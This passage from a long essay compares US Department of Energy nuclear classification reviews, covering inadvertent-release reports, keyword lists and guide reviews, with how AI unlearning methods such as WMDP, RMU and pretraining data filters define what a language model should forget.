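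The law has one large exception, which lets agencies skip the page-by-page review for records that are, under the plan's criteria, "highly unlikely" to contain RD or FRD. This is sensible for a series of files on farm exports, for example, but if a stray nuclear document is in that series, nobody may be reading the pages where a key word would appear.

### What the reports to Congress found

The law also requires DOE to report inadvertent releases to Congress. DOE checks records that other agencies have declassified and the public can already read at the National Archives. If it finds RD or FRD, the Archives withdraws the documents. The public versions of DOE's reports to Congress describe the information only in general terms.

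The first, the Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999), covered all the incidents known from before the law took effect, including some that other agencies had brought to DOE. DOE audited about 948,000 pages and found improperly released documents totalling about 14,890 pages. These were files with known problems, and the page count covers whole documents, which may have only a few classified pages each, so the ratio of about 1.6 per cent is not a reliable general error rate.

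Four months later, the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) gave a very different result. DOE found only about 40 classified pages, spread across 25 documents, in about 52 million pages.

Later results varied just as much. The Department of Energy's fourth report listed 20 documents from about 28 million pages, while its twelfth listed 489 from a batch less than a twentieth that size. The nineteenth report, from November 2005, covered an even smaller batch, and the twenty-first covered microfilm. The table compares these reports with the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). The last column is the third divided by the second.

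| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Classified pages per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | About 52 million | About 40 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | About 28 million | 60 | 2 |
| Twelfth | About 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Nineteenth | More than 150,000 | 115 | Up to 770 |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 |

The highest rate is almost a thousand times the lowest. Reviewers' skill probably did not vary that much, so the main cause is probably which files were chosen. Army files on nuclear planning will contain far more RD and FRD than ordinary correspondence. The second and twenty-fifth reports do not explain how DOE chose the files, and neither describes a random sample. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the error rate of government declassification in general.

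To measure how often reviewers miss a nuclear secret, DOE would also need to count the secrets they caught, even if it sampled pages at random. If a million pages contain ten secret pages and reviewers miss five, they have missed half, but the rate in the table would be only 5 per million. DOE's own examiners may miss some too, so the counts are better read as minimums.

The same problem affects the Department of Energy's claim in a 2007 report that training was continuing to reduce the rate of improper declassification. The rate in that report was more than eighty times the rate in the twenty-first report, but this doesn't disprove the claim, since the two reports covered different files. Outsiders can't check the claim by comparing files declassified before and after the training, because the department deleted the years of declassification from the public version.

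### What reviewers missed

The twenty-fifth report covers 515 documents written between 1950 and 1966, from seven groups of State Department and Army files. The RD in them included the mass or dimensions of fissile materials, boosting systems, gaseous diffusion technology and naval propulsion. The FRD included stockpile quantities, yields and the accuracy of delivery systems. All seven groups of files revealed storage locations, which were also the most common kind of release in the nineteenth report. This fits the booklet, where DOE names locations and stockpile quantities as the nuclear information most likely to appear in other agencies' documents.

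The booklet covers all of these subjects, so a lack of key words probably wasn't the main problem, although some agencies may have reviewed the files before they had a copy. Wrong or missing markings played a larger part. DOE found improper markings on 307 of the 515 documents and thought they might have contributed to the releases.

DOE did not fault the markings on the other 208 documents. The second report also describes an agency that failed to recognise a document marked as RD, which DOE took as a sign of a systematic problem with the agency's review of those files. Spotting a marking is much easier than judging the context of "barrier", so some of these mistakes were failures to read carefully or follow the procedure.

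### Whether the search is worth the cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) criticises DOE for continuing the search after the twenty-first report showed how little it was finding. It calls the error rate the smallest DOE had reported, though the second and fourth reports have lower rates if only the classified pages are counted. Its main objection, which doesn't depend on the rate being the lowest, is that DOE seemed to accept no risk at all, even from outdated or innocuous information, while the reviews disrupted public access to historical records.

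DOE replies in the booklet that a referral only delays a release, and that the delay is necessary and required by law. It also argues that old secrets can still be dangerous, because designs from the 1950s and 1960s are often technically simpler than modern ones and might be more useful to a country or terrorist group trying to make its first weapon.

This argument is strong for design information, but 854 of the 1,193 classified pages in the twenty-fifth report were FRD. For those pages, DOE worried that adversaries could assess the strength of the US arsenal, and that news of past deployments could harm relations with the countries that had hosted the weapons. The first concern presumably weakens as weapons leave service. In the first report, DOE had compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the released information. That case concerned the deployment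 of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s.

The published counts cannot settle the dispute because they leave out how many harmless documents reviewers referred and how long historians waited for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, DOE released the twenty-fifth report in October 2007. No later one seems to be public, although the law has required a report to Congress in every even-numbered year since 2010.

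### What a word list can and cannot catch

A word list works best for secrets with distinctive vocabulary, such as a warhead's designator or the name of a production process or storage unit. It is less reliable when people write in ordinary words. Suppose an officer wrote in a 1961 letter, "Forty of the items we discussed reached the northern depot last week." If an earlier letter shows that the items were nuclear bombs, the sentence reveals both a quantity and a location. A reviewer who reads the whole folder might notice this, but a keyword search would miss the officer's sentence because it contains no words on the list.

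This is also a case of association, since neither letter reveals the secret without the other. The Department of Energy describes a similar problem with delivery systems as one of the most common that reviewers face. The presence of a cruise missile at a base is not classified, but it may imply the presence of the missile's warhead, which usually is. DOE considers the implications so subtle that only its own highly trained staff can judge them. It therefore lists the names of missiles and guns as well as warheads. This catches more of the dangerous documents, but it must also flag many that mention a missile without implying anything about where its warheads were.

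Spelling is another difficulty for software, which has to allow for each variant that a person would recognise. The 2005 booklet has "B-61" where the 2026 edition has "B61", and DOE lists three spellings of Eniwetok, a Pacific test site.

Drawings may have no words. Under the 1996 booklet, reviewers should keep every weapon schematic classified or refer it to DOE, because virtually all such schematics are RD and their classification is hard to determine.

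The list is also deliberately incomplete. DOE noted in 1996 that the booklet's being unclassified limited its ability to identify classified information. For example, some of the terms and acronyms in TCG-NAS-2 are themselves classified, so DOE could not print them. A reviewer who found one in an old file would have to recognise the subject from the words around it.

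## The 1995–1997, 2012 and 2022 reviews of the guides

A reviewer who applies a guide correctly can still keep information secret for no good reason if the guide's topic is out of date. DOE has done several broad reviews since the end of the Cold War to find such topics. The first and widest began in February 1995, when the Under Secretary of Energy asked Albert Narath to lead a group that would decide which information still needed protection and which DOE should release.

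The review was part of Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative and covered all the information DOE protected, including RD, FRD, NSI and UCNI. According to the *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group*, the guidance on these categories filled more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. Narath's steering group divided the headquarters guides among seven working groups. All the members had clearances because they had to discuss both classified and unclassified information. The final report is dated 15 January 1997, and DOE issued an unclassified version that October.

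The working group on weaponization (the features that turn a nuclear device into a safe and usable weapon) assigned some guides to more than one member to get independent assessments. Its chair, James Wright of Sandia, asked members to question accepted practice and look for secrets that DOE could no longer keep.

The naval reactor programme reviewed its own guide, which had about 600 topics. Two laboratories assessed every topic separately and then met until they agreed, while the programme's headquarters did a similar review independently. Together they recommended declassifying or downgrading 21 items. This method could have been used to measure how often experts disagree about a topic, but the published summary gives only the final result.

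### Classifying only for an explainable risk

Before the review, DOE's policy was to balance four aims: defence and nonproliferation, peaceful uses of atomic energy, the release of environmental and health information, and the transfer of technology to American companies. Narath's group wanted to replace this balance with 11 general principles and 10 for particular subjects. The central principle was that classification must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason".

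The difference matters most for information that nobody has asked for. Suppose a guide classifies the dimensions of an old shipping crate. If officials balance competing aims, they may keep the dimensions secret because releasing them would benefit nobody in particular. Under the group's principle, they would have to release the dimensions unless someone could explain the risk.

Other principles limited how much DOE would release. One allowed it to keep obsolete technology classified. The group accepted that secrecy could only delay a country seeking its first weapon, but thought secrecy could add significantly to the time and cost of developing more advanced weapons.

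### How far secrecy can protect information

Classifying information is of little use if adversaries can easily discover it themselves. The group therefore considered how "protectable" information is, dividing it into three kinds taken from Quist's work. It called scientific information "objective".

| Kind of information | Example | How an adversary could get it | How far secrecy can protect it |
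|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective: human decisions and intentions | Military plans, shipping dates | Only from a spy or a leak | Completely, under strict control, but some of it becomes public once the event happens |
| Scientific: facts about nature | How a metal behaves under high pressure | By doing the same research | Roughly for as long as the research would take |
| Technical: methods, processes and devices | A way of making a component | By finding the same method, or another that does the same job | Often for longer than scientific information, but the delay is hard to predict |

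Scientific information can be kept secret very effectively if it comes from an unusual source, such as a nuclear test. Any country could in theory repeat the measurement, but few have the means. For technical information, estimates of how long secrecy will delay a rival can be too high or too low. A clever rival may find a cheaper way to reach the same goal, but even one with a large budget may miss a particular method for years.

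The group also thought that leaked information could still be worth protecting, since some adversaries might not have seen it or might doubt it. DOE's "no comment" policy is based on much the same reasoning.

Members of the weaponization group disagreed about how to apply these ideas to radar fuzes, which use radar to sense when a weapon has reached the place where it should explode. According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997), the topic in question made design information Confidential FRD if it revealed a fuze's transmitting frequency to within 20 per cent. For an invented fuze that transmits at 1,000 megahertz, this would cover a drawing that let a reader work out that the frequency was between 800 and 1,200 megahertz.

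Officials had classified the fuzes' frequencies because an enemy who knew them might jam a fuze and make the weapon explode too early or not at all. Most of the group wanted to declassify them. The fuzes transmit during flight tests, so anyone with the right equipment can record the signal. Modern fuzes also resist jamming, and switch to another method if the jamming is severe. Declassification would also save money, because suppliers would no longer have to protect many of the parts and tools.

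Lt. Col. Edward Saunders of the Defense Nuclear Agency dissented. He argued that some developing countries seeking nuclear weapons could not intercept the signals, so secrecy would at least delay them. This argument is weaker for jamming, because a country that could not record a test signal would probably also find it hard to jam a fuze in flight. But Saunders was worried about proliferation, and the majority also wanted to release design information that revealed the frequencies. This might help a country build its own fuze even if it could not jam an American one.

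Engineers choose a weapon's frequency, so an adversary could not derive it from the laws of physics, but it is still hard to protect because the weapon broadcasts it. As the group recognised, protection depends on whether the owner can control access to the information, as well as on which of the three kinds of information it is.

### The decision logic chart and a forgotten reason

Narath's group drew a decision logic chart to show how to apply the principles to RD. The group advised users to apply "seasoned professional judgment" at each step, and to err on the side of protection when deciding how useful information would be to an adversary. It also wanted a similar chart in the guides on safeguards and security, so that each site could assess its own risks. A fragile part of a site's defences might need a higher classification than a robust one, which might need none.

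One released example is the orientation of the nuclear explosive inside a reentry vehicle. Some guides for individual weapons classified as Confidential RD whether the primary was at the front or the back. The weaponization group's reasoning can be set out as answers to questions that follow from the principles:

1. **Is the information classified now?** It was for some weapons, but the policy was not consistent from one weapon to another.
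2. **What harm could its release do?** The group considered several possible reasons for secrecy. The orientation might reveal something about the primary, for example, or help someone plan a defence against missiles. The rule might also have been left over from the time when the physical separation of primary and secondary was secret, which ended in 1979. All of this was speculation, because the true reason had been lost.
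3. **How serious would the harm be?** Any design information that a reader could infer would be indirect and of limited value.
4. **Should it stay classified?** The group recommended declassifying it.

The advice to err on the side of protection could support keeping the rule, since the forgotten reason for it may have been a good one. The central principle supports releasing the information, since nobody could explain the risk, and the weaponization group followed that principle. For new information, DOE's current regulation also favours release in doubtful cases.

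The main report was more cautious about weapon orientation, treating its declassification only as a possibility. The question affected sailors who work and sleep near warheads, which give off a little radiation. DOE could publish the total dose at one distance from a weapon, which was enough to calculate the highest possible risk. It could not publish how the dose varied with direction, because readers might deduce the weapon's orientation. The *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* recommended releasing the directional figures only if that weapon's orientation was declassified first.

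Each topic in DOE's own guides has hidden notes that record why the information is classified, who made the original decision and how the topic has changed. The Department of Energy (2022) dates this practice back several decades, so it probably existed in some form when the weaponization group was looking for the reason for the orientation rule. That rule, however, was in guides for particular weapons, such as one from Sandia.

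### What the public asked for

DOE had already held 28 public meetings on openness, and more than 1,000 people had responded. Narath's group held two more public sessions, asked for written comments, and published a draft report for comment in February 1996. Those who replied included historians, journalists, environmentalists, health researchers and veterans. Many wanted faster access to documents, and one suggestion was to automate declassification reviews with artificial intelligence.

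People generally agreed that DOE should keep protecting critical information about weapon design. Many favored building "high fences" around the most sensitive subjects and releasing much of the rest. The group adopted this approach and recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stronger protection for 137. The unclassified version of the report leaves out both lists.

The group's responses to particular requests varied:

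- **Hazardous materials.** People living near weapons plants wanted to know about the risks to their health. The group recommended releasing which hazardous materials a weapon contained and, in most cases, how much. If the exact amount was sensitive, as with plutonium, DOE could publish a figure that the amount did not exceed. This would let outsiders estimate the worst effects of an accident without learning the design value.
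- **Stockpile numbers.** Researchers wanted the number of warheads. The group thought the Department of Defense should decide this alone, since the numbers concerned military strength.
- **Plutonium and enriched uranium.** The surplus was so large that the group saw no further reason to classify the totals.
- **Tritium.** The group did not recommend releasing how much of this radioactive form of hydrogen the government had. Half of any supply decays in about 12 years, and the United States had made none since 1988. If it failed to restart production, the figure could reveal a growing weakness.

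Plutonium and tritium were both in surplus when the group reported. The group treated them differently because the tritium surplus would not last, so publishing the total amount of tritium could become harmful later.

### The main recommendations and what became of them

The review group also made six general recommendations:

1. Congress should change the definition of RD from "all data" to all data "designated by the Secretary of Energy" on the listed subjects.
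2. Congress should let the Secretary classify specific topics in areas that DOE had already declassified.
3. Congress should allow FRD to become NSI.
4. Authors and reviewers should mark the individual parts of new RD documents.
5. DOE should use UCNI only for safeguards and physical security, which would reduce the number of UCNI documents by an estimated 80 per cent.
6. DOE should protect the 137 most sensitive topics more strictly.

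The first two were meant to work together. The first would end the "born classified" rule, which the group thought encouraged excessive secrecy. The second would make officials less timid about releasing information, because they could correct a mistake or respond to a new threat.

The weaponization group had asked for the third recommendation because it found the name "Formerly Restricted Data" (FRD) confusing and the category little different from NSI. Stan Gooch, the group's member from US Strategic Command, wanted to keep FRD because it clearly identified information about the military use of nuclear weapons.

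Congress did not adopt the first recommendation, since the Atomic Energy Act still defines RD as "all data" on the listed subjects. FRD also remains a separate category. The fourth recommendation did not become a general rule, since DOE still requires marks on individual parts only in documents without RD or FRD. The report contains only proposals, so it does not show what happened to the other recommendations.

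Some of the group's ideas, such as the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, appear in DOE's regulation. But the regulation kept some of the balancing that the group wanted to end, since the Director may consider the benefits of publication. DOE first issued the regulation in 1997, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2018), so the two texts may be similar because they date from about the same time, not because one influenced the other.

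At least one of the group's specific proposals seems to have succeeded. The group wanted DOE to release the general location of uranium of intermediate enrichment in unspecified weapons, and in 2000 DOE declassified the fact that some secondaries contain enriched uranium of any assay.

Other proposals became weaker during the review itself. The weaponization group wanted to release each weapon's requirements for reliability and resistance to nuclear effects, but keep the actual results secret. Test results could reveal where a weapon had fallen short of what its designers were aiming for, which the requirements alone would not. The final report accepted the distinction but recommended considering the requirements for release only case by case.

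### The 2012 and 2022 reviews

President Obama's 2009 order required agencies to review their classification guidance within two years of June 2010, and periodically after that. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012) describes this as the first such review across the executive branch, covering 25 agencies. The Department of Energy (2012) reports that its part took more than two years.

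The 2012 and 2022 reviews covered only NSI, because the order does not govern RD. They checked guide entries on subjects such as site security, but did not reconsider which weapon design information should be classified, a question Narath's group had examined. A separate Department of Energy programme continuously reviews RD and FRD guidance, as the Atomic Energy Act requires.

| | 2012 review | 2022 review |
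|---|---|---|
| Guidance covered | 67 headquarters guides and 11 bulletins | 128 guides checked, of which 88 had NSI topics |
| NSI topics | More than 2,800 | 3,374 |
| Who reviewed the topics | Almost 200 experts | The main author of each guide, with working groups for problems |
| Main results | Recommendations to streamline and clarify guidance | Longer secrecy for 12 topics, exemptions from automatic declassification added to 6 and removed from 2, one guide recommended for cancellation |

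These figures do not show that the number of secrets grew. DOE counted bulletins separately in 2012 but treats them as guides in the 2022 report. Counting topics is also a poor way to count secrets, because a topic in one guide may repeat a topic in another. The 2022 report makes one comparison on a consistent basis, showing that the total number of guides rose from 123 to 128 during the review. That increase came from DOE's ordinary revisions, not from the review.

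According to the plan for the 2012 review, which the Department of Energy (2011) released to Aftergood, staff first extracted the NSI topics from the guides and sorted them by subject. A small pilot group then tested the procedure. Each later group was to have a chair and about six members, who would ask what basic fact each topic protected, what damage its release could do, and whether reviewers had trouble applying the topic. A member who strongly disagreed with the group could write a minority report.

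The groups also had to compare the risk of releasing information with the cost of protecting it. If protecting information cost too much, they could recommend declassifying it even if it still met the order's requirements for secrecy. The central principle of Narath's review concerned only risk, although the weaponization group had also mentioned costs when it discussed fuzes.

During this review, the Department of Energy reported that it had approved three of the reviewed guides and cancelled two others. It had also begun work on CG-HR-4, the replacement for the guide to historical records.

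The 2022 review changed very little. It altered the durations or exemptions of at most 20 of the 3,374 topics (0.6 per cent), and shortened none of the durations. Agencies had to report on a form whether officials had considered lowering classification levels or declassifying information, but the form had no space for the number of topics changed in these ways.

The small number has at least two possible explanations. Earlier reviews and routine revisions may already have corrected most of the problems. The Department of Energy suggests this when it confirms that it carried out all the recommendations from previous reviews of this kind. Guide authors may also be less likely than outsiders to question topics in their own guides. According to the 2022 report, declassification decisions usually start with a challenge from someone who uses a guide, so an author working alone may seldom see a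 reason to declassify a topic.

DOE also has test scores that could show which topics people most often misread. To qualify at headquarters, reviewers take tests in which they classify sentences or paragraphs and cite the right topic. DOE graded 2,679 of these tests in the five years before the 2022 report, but the report does not include the scores.

The 2022 report gives the same five-year figure for the time since the previous review, which would put that review in about 2017. If DOE keeps to this interval, the next review should finish in about 2027. The legal basis for these NSI reviews had not changed by 2026.

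### Keystones

The reviewers in 2012 had to identify the "keystone" that each topic protected, meaning the essential piece of information behind it. Topics in different guides may protect the same keystone, so identifying it helps officials classify them consistently. The Department of Energy reaffirmed the idea in 2022 and revised its list of NSI keystones.

Under the related Keystone Principle, which Sinkula's handbook includes among the rules on association, authors may not split a secret into unclassified parts. Suppose the number of weapons at a base is classified. If one report states that the base has five full bunkers and another that each holds twelve weapons when full, anyone who reads both can work out that there are sixty weapons, so at least one of the two reported numbers has to be classified.

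Which number DOE should classify depends on how well it could protect each one. Anyone with a satellite photograph might count the bunkers, so it would make more sense to classify how many weapons each one holds. DOE could then let people discuss the bunkers freely.

The weaponization group found that guides often classified everything that might hint at a secret. Even an expert's trip to a facility could be classified if it revealed what the facility was working on. The group wanted DOE to discourage such classified associations because they were expensive and hard to maintain, and could make officials think a secret was safer than it was.

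Choosing the wrong keystone can also give false confidence. The weaponization group examined firing sets, which supply the energy to fire a weapon's detonators. Most facts about them were already unclassified, so for some designs a guide classified one section of the circuit as a keystone to keep the complete design secret. The purpose was to protect how the detonators performed, but the Department of Energy's experts concluded that this protection depended on keeping other facts secret. They recommended declassifying the circuit and continuing to protect those facts.

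## Forget sets in AI unlearning, compared with guide topics

Reviewers use classification guides to decide what people may write or publish. AI developers have a related problem when a language model, a program trained to predict text, has learned something they do not want it to pass on to users. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked that knowledge.

Developers usually use examples to specify what a model should unlearn. A forget set represents the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set the knowledge it should keep. A guide topic describes a kind of information in general terms, while a forget set mostly contains instances of it. This difference affects how finely a guide topic or a forget set can separate an open fact from a dangerous detail.

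### The ideal of a model that never saw the data

*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest formal definition of a forget set. The forget set is part of a dataset of questions and answers, and the retain set is the rest. Ideally, unlearning would leave the model with the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as training on the retain set alone.

Two training runs on the same data rarely end with identical parameters, because training involves random choices. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, therefore mention a stricter definition, which requires the distribution of parameters after unlearning to match the one retraining from scratch would give.

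Retraining without the forget set meets this standard by definition. But Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that it becomes more expensive as datasets and models grow. Most methods therefore only approximate retraining.

The ideal of a model trained without the unwanted data works well when someone asks a company to delete particular records, but not for hazardous knowledge, because nobody has a complete list of the text that teaches it. A fact from a research paper may also appear in a textbook and a dozen web pages, so a model trained without the paper could still learn the fact. Much of the same text also teaches ordinary science. Until someone decides which documents count as hazardous, the ideal does not describe any particular model.

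### Documents, a corpus with questions, or a name

TOFU, a benchmark that Thaker and colleagues describe, avoids these difficulties by using invented people. It has 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. Its makers trained a model on all of them, and the task is to make the model forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the set. Because information about these authors appears nowhere else, the forget set is complete, and a developer can train another model on only the remaining questions and compare the two.

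WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covers real scientific knowledge. It contains collections of documents on hazardous subjects and a separate set of test questions. The documents are only a sample of the text that teaches these subjects, so an unlearning method has to generalise from them.

RWKU goes further and gives the developer only the name of the subject the model should forget, with no collection of documents about it. Mainstream models already contain knowledge of its subjects, so researchers can test unlearning on them without first training them on those subjects.

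A name is easy to specify, but it doesn't indicate how much detail the model should forget. The Thimble, the invented warhead in the engineer's memo, has a public yield range of 1 to 1,000 kilotons and a secret yield of 60 kilotons. A developer who told a model to forget "the Thimble" would be asking it to forget the public range and the warhead's existence as well as the secret yield.

### How WMDP chose what a model should lose

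*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers. There are 1,273 questions about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. None of the three parts covers nuclear weapons. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions that such an attacker might need to answer.

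"The WMDP Benchmark" sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The highest is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as how to attack a power grid. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and the skills that precede research on software vulnerabilities. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge. The idea is that a model that loses the middle level will also lose much of the highest.

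This approach partly avoids the problem that Manley saw in 1950, because the benchmark can test for the worst secrets without stating them. Li and colleagues also immediately excluded any questions that experts flagged as worrying. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

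The drawback is that the proxy is mostly legitimate science. Removing information closely related to a secret in order to protect the secret is nearly the opposite of what a guide does. In the paired list of nuclear topics, the information most closely related to a classified detail is often the fact listed as open.

The biology forget set consists of scientific papers that the team used to write the questions. The matching retain set is a sample of general biology papers that excludes the forget papers and any containing keywords from the hazardous topics. By 2025 the forget set had 24,453 documents, and researchers had to apply for access to it. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the restriction presumably protects the selection more than any single paper. DOE's rule on compilation is based on a similar idea.

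For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 by how much technical detail it gave on offensive hacking, and the team kept only those rated 9 or higher. Under the model's instructions, a passage counted only if it had enough clear detail for a reader to carry out an operation, so a textbook passage that merely discussed hacking did not count.

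This instruction resembles a rule that sorts by level of detail, since discussion of a technique stays out of the forget set while a usable procedure goes in. But it is used only to choose which passages to collect, and the later training method does not use the ratings.

### How RMU treats a forget document

For WMDP, Li and colleagues developed a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When a model reads text, each layer converts every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation. RMU changes the model so that, on hazardous text, the activations at one chosen layer become useless to later layers.

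Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. RMU's forget loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here x<sub>f</sub> is a text of L<sub>f</sub> tokens from the forget set, and M<sub>updated</sub>(t) is the activation of token t in the model being trained. The vector **u** points in a random direction that the developer picks once and keeps fixed, and c sets how large the activation should become. The formula takes the squared distance between each token's activation and the target c**u**, and averages it over the tokens and the texts.

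The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the activation that the original model gives the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets the weight given to keeping knowledge. Li and colleagues found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and change the parameters of that layer and the two before it.

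RMU's forget loss gives every token in every forget document the same target, c**u**, and has no term for how dangerous a sentence is. It therefore treats a sentence that a reviewer would release the same way as one the reviewer would withhold. Suppose a 100-token document has 90 tokens of harmless background and 10 that give a secret. If all the tokens start equally far from the target, the background accounts for nine-tenths of the forget loss.

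DOE's reviewers also mark a document as a unit, but its unclassified sentences can still go into a separate version. The RMU loss has no equivalent to this separation.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, seemed closer to a rule about detail because it was designed to leave the model with a beginner's knowledge of the subject. It steered the activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. When Li and colleagues tested its parts, they found that it worked by making the activations larger, which apparently disrupted the model's processing of the subject. They also found that the novice direction was unnecessary, so RMU uses a random one.

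The analysis by Dang and colleagues fits this account. They show mathematically that pushing activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. A person who follows a guide can still answer a question about the Thimble accurately by giving the public range, but RMU doesn't give the model a comparable answer to use.

### What the models lost

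The table gives percentages of correct answers before and after Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models. MMLU is a general exam with questions on 57 subjects, and the last three rows are subjects within it. Random guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
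| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to chance, while the overall MMLU score dropped by no more than two points. But that average includes large losses in subjects close to the hazardous material. Two of the models fell to about chance on MMLU's virology section, which consists of ordinary exam questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

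The choice of retain set probably explains part of the damage. Li and colleagues had built retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set. If the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. Li and colleagues therefore used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, which left little in the training to protect harmless virology, the subject that most needed protection.

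*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still takes its forget sets from WMDP and uses Wikitext as the retain set. Its method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU for two models. That is progress on the benchmark, but both methods learn what to forget from hazardous papers and what to keep from general encyclopedia articles.

A very low WMDP score is also hard to interpret. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent on the biology questions. A model that had never seen hazardous biology might therefore score well above 25 per cent by picking up on such patterns. If so, an RMU model with 31 per cent may be further from the ideal of retraining than a model with 40 per cent, because it has lost some of its ability to handle the questions.

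### A simple filter on the same questions

Thaker and colleagues tested whether WMDP needed unlearning. They left Zephyr-7B unchanged and used another language model, LLaMA-2-7b, to screen the questions. LLaMA-2-7b first checked whether a question was about subjects like biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would be appropriate for a general college exam. If it classified the question as inappropriate, they instructed Zephyr-7B to give a random incorrect answer.

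| Test on Zephyr-7B | Unchanged | RMU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 37.4 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 48.2 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.6 |

The filter blocked much less hazardous knowledge than RMU did, but it kept most of the virology and nearly all of the computer security. It used none of the WMDP documents. Thaker and colleagues conclude that the filter captured the main difference between WMDP's forget and retain questions, which is whether they need expert knowledge. Their test assumed that users ask direct questions and do not try to trick the filter, so it is not evidence that the filter would stop a determined attacker.

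A guide's boundaries often have little to do with expertise. Knowing that the Thimble yields 60 kilotons takes no more training than knowing that it yields between 1 and 1,000 kilotons. A general discussion of how engineers might harden a weapon could take years of study to understand and still be unclassified. A filter based on whether a question belonged on a college exam would not help in either case, so a method could do well on WMDP and still be unable to apply any topic from the paired list.

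On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues used an even simpler filter, which blocked any answer that contained the name of an author in the forget set. It caught 92 to 100 per cent of the forget questions and blocked none of the others, because nearly every question is about exactly one named author. They recommend that benchmarks connect items in more complicated ways, so that a program cannot sort them by looking for a name. The State Department reviewer's folder of 1961 letters, in which "the items we discussed" means nuclear bombs, would be a test of that kind.

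### Removing documents before training

Developers can come closer to the ideal by filtering the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without documents on hazardous biology.

Their procedure is much like the one DOE uses for old government files, in which a word list flags a document and a trained reviewer decides about it:

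1. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. A program looked for these terms in every training document. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent of the main training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, judged the meaning of the rest and removed those it found hazardous.

The researchers used the classifier only for the last phase of training, in which developers give extra weight to high-quality and specialised text. There the two-stage filter removed 4.96 per cent of documents, compared with 9.36 per cent for the word list alone. For the main training data, the researchers always used the word list alone, which removed 8.42 per cent. Even so, the filtered models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The models did no better than chance on the biology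 questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The whole filtering process took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

A few hundred steps of further training can usually restore knowledge that was removed from a model after training, while the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text.

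Filtering still applies to whole documents, so if a paper contains a harmless overview and one dangerous paragraph, the filter keeps or removes both. The first step also depends on WMDP's forget set, so the subjects chosen for that set in 2024 influenced which documents the later models never saw. The filter is cruder than DOE's screening in one respect, because a referral to DOE only delays a document's release, while the word list permanently removes a document from that model's training data.

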